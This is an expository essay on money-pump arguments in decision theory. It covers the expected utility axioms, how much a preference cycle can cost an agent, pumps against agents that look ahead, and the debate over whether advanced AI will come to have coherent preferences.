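# Money pumps and agents whose exploitability is small or bounded

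## What a money pump is and what it is meant to show

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with less of something it values and nothing in return, even though its preferences permit each trade. The agent can be anything that acts on preferences, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and economists have used money pumps to argue that rational preferences must have the structure that expected utility theory describes. More recently, people who think about advanced AI have used the same argument to predict that capable systems will end up with preferences of that structure, because they will not keep losing things in this way.

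*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a job negotiation in 1955. A candidate has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). Two more contracts are on the dean's desk, an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first job carries more prestige for only a little less money. But they prefer C to A, because C pays a lot more.

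The dean knows all this and charges $20 for every swap. He replaces the candidate's contract A with C, then C with B, and then B with A. The candidate now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. The dean has given up nothing, and he offers C again.

No single swap looks foolish. In the first, the candidate pays $20 once for an extra $1,000 a year, and in each of the other two they buy a step up in rank that they value above $500 of salary. The problem comes from combining the swaps, because the candidate always prefers one step of rank to $500 but prefers $1,000 to two steps. Strict preferences that run in a circle like this, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, form a preference cycle. The dean is the exploiter, the party who offers the trades and keeps what the agent loses.

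The dean needs only one payment, so he could offer the swaps from A to C and from C to B for free and charge only for the last step. For this to work, the candidate must prefer A to B by enough to still prefer A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, to B. An option made worse by a small payment is called a soured option. The payment need not be money. As Gustafsson points out, a person who does not care about money shows no defect in giving it away, so the exploiter has to take something the agent wants to keep.

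Gustafsson adds that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. A candidate who knew the dean's plan could look ahead and defeat this simple scheme, though Gustafsson constructs others for agents with foresight.

### Preferences and the four axioms

The formal theory starts from one relation, "at least as preferred as", and defines the others in terms of it. An agent strictly prefers X to Y when it finds X at least as preferred as Y but not Y at least as preferred as X. It is indifferent between X and Y when the relation holds in both directions, and has a preferential gap between them when the relation holds in neither.

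Indifference and a preferential gap look the same from outside, since in both cases the agent might take either option. They can be distinguished by adding a small price to one option. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the apple once the orange costs a penny. Someone with a preferential gap between them, who cannot weigh the fruits' qualities against each other, will still have no preference. The distinction would not matter without some practical difference like this. Gustafsson notes that if an agent satisfied expected utility theory, merely relabelling all its indifferences as gaps would not make it more exploitable.

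This literature calls preferences coherent if they satisfy four axioms, or basic rules. One of these, completeness, rules out preferential gaps by requiring the agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. The person stuck between the apple and the orange violates completeness. An agent can satisfy it without having a stored verdict on every conceivable pair. Gustafsson compares the agent to a calculator, which keeps no list of sums but works out the answer to any sum someone enters.

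Transitivity requires that if an agent finds X at least as preferred as Y, and Y at least as preferred as Z, it also finds X at least as preferred as Z. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, so these preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose the drinker also wants to cut down on sugar, and so reasonably breaks ties in taste by preferring the cup with less. The drinker then strictly prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle.

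Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y should still prefer X when the same chance of a third thing is mixed into both. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a one-in-two chance of $3 million, to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Some of them would also rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million than a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since now they might get nothing either way. But the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each, so having both preferences violates the axiom.

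Under continuity, no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then they must prefer some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefer Y to some other gamble between X and Z. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, violates continuity if they refuse to accept even a tiny risk of death for a second bar.

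Together the axioms make it possible to assign numbers to outcomes. In a finite list of outcomes, the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the axioms (mainly continuity) guarantee that the agent finds some lottery between the best and the worst exactly as good as the outcome itself. The probability of the best in that lottery is the outcome's utility. By independence, the agent is indifferent if each outcome in a gamble is replaced with its matching lottery. Every gamble is therefore equivalent, for the agent, to a single lottery between the best and the worst outcome. The chance of the best in that lottery is the sum, over all the outcomes in the original gamble, of probability times utility. Since the agent wants a higher chance of the best, it ranks gambles by that sum, their expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate the sum, only to choose as if it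 did.

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gives an example of why a ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide a choice. A congressman has introduced a bill for federal aid to schools that excludes districts practising racial discrimination. He gives the full bill one chance in three of passing, but without the exclusion it is practically certain to pass. He likes the full bill best, the weakened bill second and defeat least. To decide which bill to pursue, he also needs utilities, which measure how much he values each outcome relative to the others. If the full bill has utility 1 and defeat has utility 0, he should hold out for the full bill only if the weakened bill has a utility below one third.

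Gustafsson claims to have money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence. For continuity, no argument from sure loss is known. He offers only what he regards as almost a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an improvement whose probability can be as close to zero as the exploiter likes. Some agents violate continuity but cannot be made to take a sure loss. One example is an agent that compares gambles first by their chance of the very worst outcome, and looks at the next-worst only to break ties. Given an orderly ranking of outcomes, this agent satisfies the other three axioms but violates continuity, and no series of trades will impose a sure loss on it (Gustafsson cites Kowalczyk 2020 for this result). Avoiding sure losses is therefore not enough to make an agent satisfy expected utility theory.

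Some of the arguments for the axioms depend on other axioms. The argument for completeness uses none of the other three, but the argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the argument for independence assumes both. A way to keep preferential gaps without being pumped would therefore undermine the arguments for all three axioms. It would not affect the argument against preference cycles, which does not assume completeness.

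### Where the argument comes from

The example of the professor and the bribes comes from Davidson and colleagues. In their version, a cynical department head sells Mr. S. the associate professorship in place of the assistant one, then the full professorship for another $25. The story ends as the department head is about to name his terms for the third swap. A footnote credits the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

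Their main complaint against Mr. S. was that his preferences cannot guide a choice, which is the basic purpose of preferences. They held that a choice is rational only if the chooser prefers no other available option. Whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another one on offer, so he cannot choose rationally even if nobody charges him anything. Gustafsson doubts that the three meant to show that Mr. S. would pay for something he could have kept for free. He traces the now-standard version of the argument to 1965, and the term "money pump" to a paper of that year by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

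### Two uses of the argument

Davidson and colleagues discussed the "normative aspects" of their axioms separately from the axioms' value for describing and predicting behaviour. A similar distinction is needed for money pumps, which people have used for two quite different purposes.

In the normative use, the mere possibility of a sure loss shows that an agent's preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's argument of this kind has two main premises, that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free and that whether you are rational cannot depend on luck. So if a set of preferences would force you to be irrational in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, including those with no exploiter. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has objected to the parallel argument for beliefs on the grounds that an agent may think it very unlikely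 that it will ever meet such an exploiter. Gustafsson answers that the likelihood is irrelevant. He also says explicitly that his argument does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones tend to have bad effects.

The size of the loss doesn't matter to the normative argument, as long as it is greater than zero so that the exploiter can charge something. Davidson and colleagues compared formal conditions on preference to the conditions logic sets on belief. Someone who believes both that a shop is open and that it is shut has made a mistake even if they never walk there, and nobody would defend those beliefs by pointing out that the walk is short. The normative argument does have contestable premises. One can disagree with Gustafsson by denying that preferences are irrational now if they would fail only in a contrived situation, but that objection doesn't depend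 on how large the loss would be.

In its predictive use, the argument is about what capable agents will be like. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, imagines a system that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It travels in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. This loss occurs even if nobody exploits the system. Where there are competitors, they have an incentive to find such flaws and profit from them, so markets and natural selection push agents toward rationality. But Omohundro observes that this pressure acts only on flaws that somebody is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would instead examine its own structure for every possible vulnerability and want to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

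Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which asks why an artificial intelligence should care about a formalism that academics happen to favour. A companion piece, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, states the forecast more carefully. It says that strong and general enough optimisation should eliminate violations of coherence that are so easy to compute that a human could predict them, though violations that are harder to find may remain. *There are no coherence theorems*, which criticises this line of thought, states the argument more bluntly. In its version, theorems show that an agent which does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow strategies that some available alternative beats. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow such strategies, so they will maximise expected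 utility. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, disputes the forecast at each stage.

Asking how much the agent loses is a serious objection here, because the forecast depends on something causing the agent to change. That could be a competitor, a training process, a programmer or the agent itself, but a loss provides a motive only in proportion to its size and frequency. Repair also takes resources, as Omohundro acknowledges in his proviso. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that the arguments suggest "non-zero pressure" toward coherence, but such pressure may be too weak to change the agent.

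Suppose that the 1955 candidate meets one corrupt dean in a lifetime, and that the dean stops after a single round. The cycle has cost the candidate $60. A week spent working out a consistent view of rank and pay would cost about $96 in salary at $5,000 a year, so by the candidate's own standards the cycle is not worth fixing. If the dean goes round a second time, the loss exceeds that amount and the cycle is worth fixing. The candidate's preferences and Gustafsson's verdict on them are the same in both cases, but the total loss is different. To make a forecast about the candidate, we therefore need the total loss as well as the exploitability per round.

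## How much a preference cycle can cost

The loss is easiest to calculate for a myopic agent, which judges each trade on its own merits without looking ahead. Its total loss depends on how much it pays per trip round the cycle and how many trips it makes. An agent with foresight may lose a different amount.

### The price of one lap

Suppose the agent holds A. It will pay up to 1p to swap A for C, up to 2p to swap C for B, and up to 3p to swap B for A. At those prices it is indifferent, so the exploiter asks for slightly less each time. After three swaps the agent has A again and has lost just under 6p, which is its exploitability per lap.

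A coherent agent could also pay 1p for the first swap and 2p for the second, but it would then value B at 3p more than A, so it would swap B for A only if somebody paid it at least 3p. If we count that as a price of minus 3p, its three prices add up to zero. The same is true of any loop of trades, as long as the agent's valuations don't shift as it gains and loses pennies, because each price is the difference in value between two things and the differences cancel round a loop. The sum round the loop therefore measures, in pence, how far an agent is from coherence.

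An agent with a cycle of strict preferences would pay something for every swap, so a full lap costs it more than the most it would pay for any single swap. That total can be small only if the agent barely distinguishes the options. The job candidate of 1955 saw clearer differences than that, and would presumably have paid far more than $20 for the first swap. The dean chose to ask for $60, but he could have taken more.

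### How many laps

The total loss is the price of a lap multiplied by the number of laps. An agent with £60 and the prices above can complete about a thousand laps before it runs out of money. If the agent also has an income, the exploiter can keep taking that.

This calculation assumes that the agent's prices stay the same as it gets poorer, an assumption Gustafsson makes explicit. If the agent's preferences are unaffected when every option becomes a penny better or worse, he can extend one of his schemes until the agent pays over $1,000,000 for something it could have kept for free. He presents this as a response to Raymond Burros, who complained in 1974 that agents with cyclic preferences need only suffer negligible losses. But the loss is this large only because of the assumption, and many agents will not satisfy it over a range of a million dollars. Someone who pays for slightly better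 coffee when they are comfortable may stop when they are short of money.

If the agent's cycle disappears once it has less than £59.40, it loses only about 60p, over ten laps. In general, an agent without an income loses roughly the difference between its starting wealth and the wealth at which its cycle disappears. If another agent's prices shrink in proportion to its wealth, so that each lap takes a thousandth of what is left, it loses half its money in about 700 laps and never quite loses all of it.

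The agent may also limit its loss by noticing what is happening. Gustafsson cites a finding by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously. He does not see this as a problem for the argument, since he thinks someone who revises their preferences to escape has learned its lesson. An agent that notices after ten laps has lost 60p, though one that loses only 6p per lap may take longer to notice than one that loses $60.

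Finally, the exploiter may run out of suitable offers. *Money pumping*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes two kinds of pump. A strong money pump returns both parties to the situation they started in, so the exploiter can repeat it at once. A weak money pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, but a lottery has been drawn, and the exploiter needs a new one to repeat the pump. The post argues that intransitive preferences expose an agent to the strong kind, while an agent that violates only independence and satisfies the other axioms is open only to the weak kind. A preference cycle over ordinary goods can therefore be exploited repeatedly without new lotteries, whereas a person with inconsistent preferences about gambles on $1 million and $3 million may lose money only once for each suitable gamble, and such gambles may be rare.

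### Payments smaller than the smallest coin

Now suppose the smallest coin is 5p. The agent will pay at most 3p for any single swap, so it will refuse all three if it has to pay for them. It will still make the swaps if they are free, but then it loses no money however many times it goes round the cycle.

*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, another forum post, turns this into a general defence of very slight cycles. If a dollar is too much to charge, an exploiter can look for something less valuable, but the post points out that payments of arbitrarily low value need not exist.

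The standard reply is that the exploiter can charge the agent a chance of paying 5p instead of a fixed sum. The chance is just under one in five for the swap from A to C, and just under two in five and three in five for the other two swaps. If the agent regards a one-in-five chance of losing 5p as equivalent to losing 1p for certain, it will accept all three offers and lose just under 6p a lap on average. About one lap in five will be free, but the chance of ten free laps in a row is less than one in ten million. The exploiter is no longer certain to make money, but still risks nothing. Gustafsson suggests the same adjustment for agents that care only about things that come in whole units, such as coins.

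*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* replies that arbitrarily small probabilities need not exist either. To run a lottery, the exploiter needs a physical way of producing the right chance, such as flipping coins. The agent's preference could be so slight that it would accept only a one-in-Graham's-number chance of being charged. Graham's number is too large to write out in ordinary notation, and nobody could flip enough coins to produce that chance.

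The rejoinder is correct, but it applies only to agents with extremely slight preferences. Each extra flip halves the chance of a run of heads, so the exploiter can reach tiny probabilities quickly. Suppose the agent will pay only a trillionth of a penny for each swap. The exploiter must then charge 5p with a probability below one in five trillion, and 43 heads in a row is rarer than that. But the exploiter's average takings shrink along with the probability. At three trillionths of a penny per lap, the exploiter would need more than a trillion laps to expect a total of 5p. This agent can be pumped in principle, but its expected loss is negligible.

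Some agents with cyclic preferences can't be exploited even with lotteries. The reply assumes continuity, since it requires the agent to accept some small risk of losing a coin to get A instead of B. An agent could refuse any such risk and use its cyclic preferences only to choose between options that cost the same. It would always choose A over B at the same price, and it would trade around the cycle indefinitely for free, but it would never pay to trade. The post describes this agent as almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between all three options, and expresses doubt that its existence implies anything.

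### Intransitive preferences without a strict cycle

Suppose the agent still prefers A to B and B to C, by the same amounts as before, but is now indifferent between C and A. Its preferences are still intransitive, but it will not pay to swap A for C and has no reason to accept even a free swap.

The exploiter can get round this by offering C and a bonus of 0.1p in exchange for A, which the agent accepts because the bonus breaks the tie. They then sell B to the agent for just under 2p, and A for just under 3p. The lap costs the agent just under 4.9p, compared with just under 6p for the full cycle. *Money pumping* describes the bonus as a tiny trinket that the exploiter hands over at each trade where the agent is indifferent, and later gets back.

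The small-bonus method also works on the coffee drinker who cares only about taste and whose only strict preference is for three lumps of sugar over one. In each lap of the cycle, the exploiter has to pay two bonuses and can charge for only one swap. If the drinker will pay up to 3p to have three lumps instead of one, each lap costs the drinker just under 2.8p.

The method works only if the bonus is enough to break the tie. Gustafsson considers someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and would remain so if the trip to Boston cost $1. A bonus of a tenth of a penny would not give this person a preference. Gustafsson replies that indifference that survives small changes behaves just like a preferential gap, for which he has a separate money pump. He also concedes a problem of circularity. The method assumes that an agent indifferent between C and A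 must prefer C to a soured A, which is a special case of transitivity, the axiom the argument is supposed to support.

In a 2010 article, Gustafsson proposed a method that needs no bonuses. It uses three events, exactly one of which will happen, and three bets that each assign the outcomes A, B and C to those events in a different order.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | A | B | C |
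| Bet 2 | B | C | A |
| Bet 3 | C | A | B |

In event 1, bet 1 gives the agent A where bet 2 gives B, and the agent prefers A to B. In event 2, bet 1 gives B where bet 2 gives C, and the agent prefers B to C. In event 3, bet 1 gives C where bet 2 gives A, and the agent is indifferent between them. A dominance principle says that an agent should prefer a bet that is never worse and sometimes better, so the agent should prefer bet 1 to bet 2. By the same reasoning, it should prefer bet 2 to bet 3 and bet 3 to bet 1. These strict preferences form a cycle, and the exploiter can trade the bets instead of the goods.

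The cost of going once around the cycle hardly changes. If the three events are equally likely and the agent values a bet at its average payout, each swap is worth a third of 5p (2p plus 3p), or about 1.7p. Three swaps cost the agent just under 5p.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, finds two obstacles to applying the dominance principle, though he does not question the principle itself. He discusses the coffee drinker's pattern, where only one of the three preferences is strict, so each bet beats another in only one event. The exploiter can choose the events, but the agent has its own beliefs about how likely they are. If it thinks one of them is impossible, it loses its strict preference between two of the bets, which breaks the cycle. This obstacle is less serious for the agent that strictly prefers A to B and B to C, because each of its bets beats the next in two events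 and it would have to rule out more than one event to escape.

Mongin's deeper objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event happens. He imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso, who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. If he is in excellent shape, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is in poor shape, equally horrendous. He will care which mountain he climbs only if his fitness is fair and the mountains differ enough. He prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but is indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the others. If the three events are these three states of fitness, the climber has a strict preference in only one of them, and the bets do not form a cycle. Mongin argues that spinning a roulette wheel instead would not help, because the climber's fitness would still be uncertain whichever colour came up. He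 concludes that Gustafsson's argument is valid but limited in scope.

An exploiter who can offer bonuses can get around both obstacles. If a penny is enough to tip the climber from Mont Blanc to Monte Rosa, and another penny from Monte Rosa to Gran Paradiso, the exploiter can then charge him to go back to Mont Blanc. The bets matter for the theoretical question of whether rationality requires transitivity, but how much an agent can lose depends more on whether small bonuses break its ties.

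### Steps too small to notice

The coffee drinker's indifference comes from a limited sense of taste. The psychologist Duncan Luce formalized such limits in 1956 with a structure called a semiorder. In its simplest version, every option has a value on a scale, and the agent prefers one option to another if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Otherwise the agent is indifferent. Strict preferences in a semiorder never form a cycle, but indifference is not transitive, because a series of unnoticeable differences can add up to a noticeable one.

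This lets an agent lose a lot in a single lap. Suppose a wine drinker has a £20 bottle and cannot taste a difference in quality worth 50p or less. An exploiter offers to swap it for a bottle that is 50p worse, plus a penny. The drinker tastes no difference and accepts. After forty such swaps, the drinker has a worthless bottle and 40p. They can easily taste how much better the original was, and will pay up to £19.50 to get it back. The lap costs them about £19, although no single swap made the wine more than 50p worse.

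The wine drinker loses because they notice the penny but not the change in the wine. If the threshold applied to the wine and the money together, they would not notice the penny either. The exploiter would then have to offer more than £1 to make a swap clearly attractive, because the bonus must cover the 50p drop in quality and still exceed the threshold. Forty such bonuses would cost over £40, which is more than the exploiter could get back. A drinker with this combined threshold can lose only by accepting trades they have no preference for.

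The best-known example of this kind of loss comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990), in which a person wears a medical device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. Once a week the wearer may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but may never turn it down again. At every setting it seems better to go on, since the next one feels no worse and pays $10,000. After a thousand weeks, the wearer has $10 million and is in so much pain that they would give it all back to return to 0.

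The wearer gets money in return for the pain, so this is not yet a money pump. It would become one if somebody charged them slightly more than $10 million to return to where they started. In either case, the wearer is badly off after a single pass.

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. If every setting felt exactly like the one before as the wearer turned the dial up, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0. At least one step must make a difference, even if it only changes the probability of discomfort. For example, the wearer might have an 18% chance of feeling slight discomfort at any given moment at setting 10, and a 19% chance at setting 11. They also reject the claim that there is a fixed threshold below which changes in the current always go unnoticed. A meter that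 shows only whole kilovolts is imprecise, but if the voltage rises gradually, some tiny increase must change the display from 0 to 1.

The argument shows that the wearer has a reason to stop somewhere, but not that they will stop. Voorhoeve and Binmore also consider a version of the puzzle, due to the philosopher Erik Carlson, in which each step may cause a little more pain. They think the wearer goes wrong by using a common shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect and different in another, people tend to ignore the first respect and decide by the second. The pain at adjacent settings is similar but the money differs, so the wearer takes the money every time.

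The same shortcut can produce a strict preference cycle. Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose experiments led people to make intransitive choices. In the example, an employer scores three job applicants for intelligence and experience. Applicant x scores 2 and 6, y scores 3 and 4, and z scores 4 and 2. The employer ignores differences of one point and gives priority to intelligence when both differences are larger. The employer chooses x over y and y over z, because in each pair the applicants differ by only one point in intelligence and the chosen one has more experience. But x and z differ by two points in intelligence, so the employer chooses z over x.

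Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that the wearer can avoid the trap by comparing distant settings with setting 0 and putting a price on each. In their illustration, the wearer values setting 11 at $60,000 more than setting 0, and setting 749 at $50,000 less. A wearer who goes from 11 to 749 ends up $110,000 worse off by their own valuation, despite receiving $7.38 million on the way. This is a mistake of only about $150 a step over 738 steps, or 1.5% of each payment.

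The size of each mistake therefore limits the loss per lap, but the limit grows with the number of steps. If an agent misjudges each trade by at most 2p compared with some coherent set of values, a loop of three trades costs it at most 6p and a loop of a thousand trades at most £20. The total stays small if the loops are short, the mistakes are slight, and the agent stops after a few laps because it notices, its preferences change or the offers end. The total can become large if somebody arranges many small steps in a row, or repeats a short loop without changing what the agent is willing to pay. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that people can use the shortcut without much harm because most environments are not designed to exploit its weaknesses.

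## Whether foresight, a fixed plan or refusing to trade stops the loss

The agent in the running example will pay up to 1p to swap A for C, 2p to swap C for B and 3p to swap B for A. If it is myopic, it loses just under 6p each time it goes round the cycle. A common reply, which the philosopher Frederic Schick made in 1986, is that a person who sees what the exploiter is doing can stop the pump by turning down an offer. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz accepts that this works against the usual series of trades, but describes another series against which it fails.

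### Looking ahead

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices by backward induction, working from the last choice to the first. In the standard pump, the exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and leaves at the first refusal. Suppose he charges just under the most the agent would pay for each trade.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would be holding B and would pay just under 3p for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A after paying nearly 5p more, while refusing would leave it with C. The agent prefers C to A even at the same price, so it would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and having C for just under 1p. The agent prefers C, so it accepts the first offer, refuses the second and keeps C. The exploiter has received just under 1p, but the agent has something it values more than what it gave up, so it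 has lost nothing.

Rabinowicz shows that the same is true of longer cycles and of pumps that run for many laps. Suppose the agent predicted that it would trade for at least one full lap and finish with B. It would then have held B earlier, after fewer payments, and could have stopped there. Since it prefers B with more money to B with less, it would have stopped, which contradicts the prediction. A sophisticated agent therefore always leaves this kind of pump before the end of the first lap.

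An agent that looks ahead without predicting its own behaviour may do no better than a myopic one. Under what Gustafsson calls naive choice, an agent picks the best outcome that any available plan could reach and sets off towards it, without considering whether it will keep to the plan. In a cycle, every outcome is worse than some other, so a naive agent needs a rule for choosing among them. Gustafsson considers a rule that rejects an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. The rule rejects A-minus, because A beats both A-minus and B, the only option that A-minus beats. But it allows A, B and C, so the agent may aim for B and make the first two trades. By the third offer, the agent can no longer keep A for free, so the rule no longer rejects A-minus, and the agent may pay to get A back. It can lose just under 6p a lap.

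### Exploiters who repeat their offers

Rabinowicz first argued that foresight defeats the money pump, but in 1997 he found a counterexample. In it, a persistent exploiter makes three offers in all, and if the agent refuses one, he repeats it as his next offer.

The agent accepts the final offer whatever it holds, because the offer is always something it prefers and no more offers follow. If it holds C at the second offer, accepting leads to B and then to A, while refusing leads only to B. It prefers A to B by more than the extra charge, so it accepts. If it refused the first offer and still holds A, accepting the second leads to C and then to B, while refusing leads only to C, so it accepts for the same reason. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A after three payments, while refusing it leads to B after two. The agent accepts, makes all three trades and loses just under 6p, as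 much as the myopic agent.

The agent could keep A by refusing three times, but it predicts that it would not. It expects that refusing now would only mean making one fewer trade by the end, and the last trade is always worth its price. Rabinowicz proves that this holds for any number of laps, provided the payments never reverse the agent's preferences. If the exploiter announces ten laps in advance, the sophisticated agent loses just under 60p.

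The weak point in the backward-induction argument is its assumption that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally later. To work out what would follow a refusal, the agent has to imagine having just made a choice that backward induction rules out, yet still expect to choose rationally afterwards. Gustafsson shows how a lack of this trust could block the pump. Suppose the agent expects that accepting the first offer would lead to further blunders and leave it with C, while refusing would leave it with B. It should then refuse. These expectations are consistent, because accepting is irrational and the agent expects blunders only after an irrational choice.

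Rabinowicz thought that in a short pump, an agent confident of its own rationality could dismiss an earlier lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), replies that some agents are less confident. He also points out that the agent must predict what it would do after refusing twice, and two lapses in a row look less like a coincidence.

### Paying at the start

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this difficulty by reversing the order of the offers. The agent again starts with A. The exploiter first offers A-minus for A, which amounts to asking for money in return for nothing. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if it refuses that, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the series. The table works backwards from the last offer.

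| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | C |
| Second: B for A | B | C, from the third offer | B |
| First: A-minus for A | A-minus | B, from the second offer | A-minus |

The agent pays to keep A, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

The agent pays only once, and the amount depends on how strongly it prefers A to B. If the exploiter asked for more than 3p, the agent would rather refuse and end up with B. An agent that starts with B can lose at most 2p in this way, and one that starts with C at most 1p.

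The exploiter can raise these limits by putting prices on the later offers, even though the agent will never accept them. Suppose C costs just under 1p and B costs just under 3p. The agent would still choose C over A at the third offer, and B over C at the second, because B costs less than 2p more than C. The most it will pay to keep A is now just under 6p, again the full price of a lap, because the alternative is to pay nearly 3p for B.

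After paying, the agent still has A, so the exploiter can come back. If the later offers carry prices, the next visit will cost just under 6p whichever option the agent holds, so knowing that the exploiter will return gives it no reason to choose differently now. Ten visits cost just under 60p. The exploiter can also combine them into one list of thirty offers and collect the whole 60p at the start. The scheme that takes over $1,000,000 for A uses the same kind of list, with just over 100 million offers, each costing one cent more than the one after it. The agent accepts the first offer only because it believes that the exploiter would go through with the rest.

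A myopic agent, by contrast, loses nothing in the three-offer version. It sees no reason to give money away, refuses to swap A for B, and then accepts C. An exploiter who uses this pump therefore has to know that the agent looks ahead, whereas the persistent exploiter's offers work both on agents that look ahead and on those that don't.

The upfront pump needs less trust in the agent's later rationality because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The agent would then reach the second offer without having done anything irrational, so it would have no reason to doubt itself. If it were also rational to refuse the second offer, the agent would expect to choose C at the third. But it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would be irrational, and a rational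 agent would take B. Since the agent prefers A-minus to B, refusing the first offer is irrational too. The argument assumes that the agent is rational, and trusts itself to be rational, only at points it can reach without making a mistake.

### Paying to avoid information

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) uses a pump of the same kind against agents whose preferences need not form a cycle. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on a known chance than on an unknown one. Suppose there are two urns of red and black balls. The agent knows that half the balls in the first urn are red, but knows nothing about the proportion in the second. It prefers a ticket that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from the first urn to the same ticket for the second urn, and it has the same preference when the tickets are on black. Daniel Ellsberg,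 who made such examples famous in 1961, thought that people could choose like this without needlessly giving anything up.

Suppose someone draws one ball from each urn and announces only whether the colours match. If they match, the two red tickets pay out in exactly the same cases, so the agent no longer prefers one to the other. The same is true of the two black tickets. If the colours differ, the red ticket from the first urn pays out exactly when the black ticket from the second does, and the other two tickets also pay out together. So if the agent still prefers red from the first urn to red from the second, it must also prefer black from the second urn to black from the first. The agent therefore knows in advance that for at least one colour, it will stop preferring the first urn whatever the announcement is.

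Suppose the colour is red and the agent would pay up to $5 to have the first ticket instead of the second. It holds the first ticket, which has a $1 fee. The exploiter asks for another $2 to make no further offers. If the agent refuses, it will hear the announcement, and the exploiter will then offer to swap the first ticket for the second, with no fee. The agent knows that it would accept, because by then it would either prefer the second ticket anyway or see no difference between the tickets except the fee. But it now prefers the first ticket to the second, even after paying $3 in total. So it pays the $2, although it could have heard the announcement, refused the swap and kept its ticket without paying the extra $2.

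In effect, the agent pays to avoid learning something. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) classes this with being money pumped, since in both cases another available strategy would have served the agent better. The agent loses a single payment, which must be less than the $5 by which it prefers the known urn.

This pump also ends as soon as the agent makes the recommended choice. If refusing to pay were rational, the agent would reach the announcement without having made a mistake, choose rationally there, and end up with the second ticket. Since it would rather pay than end up with that ticket, refusing was not rational. Elga and Gustafsson therefore don't have to assume that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. They do assume that it can rank all the bets, before and after the announcement, and that it ignores what a ticket would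 have paid in cases the announcement has excluded. They set aside agents for whom ambiguity only breaks ties, since such agents would never pay to avoid it. A variant of the scheme works on myopic and naive agents. They acknowledge that there are many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability, and that someone would still need to show that agents without such preferences are safe from exploitation.

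### Trades that are attractive whatever comes next

Dougherty's money pump works on an agent with foresight and does not rely on backward induction. He imagines an agent that owns a pint of each of three flavours of ice cream. The exploiter offers to swap the first flavour for the second, the second for the third and the third for the first. The agent prefers each swap and will pay for it. Accepting any one offer leaves the agent with a pint it likes better than the pint it gives up, whatever it does about the other two. Accepting is therefore the dominant choice each time, and the agent need not predict anything. It ends up with the same three pints it started with and, at the prices in the running example, just under 6p less.

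This works only for goods that the agent can own several of, and only if its preference between two pints doesn't depend on what else it owns. Dougherty admits that his argument doesn't apply to someone whose preferences form a cycle when they have one pint but not when they have two. It wouldn't apply to the job candidate of 1955 either, who could hold only one post.

The agent's decisions must also have no effect on each other. If accepting the first offer would cause the agent to accept them all, and refusing it would cause the agent to refuse them all, the agent is choosing between losing money and keeping it. Dougherty thinks it is enough if the agent's choices don't change its preferences and it always bases its choices on them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because one choice might make the agent less rational later, and an irrational agent could refuse a trade precisely because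 it prefers to accept.

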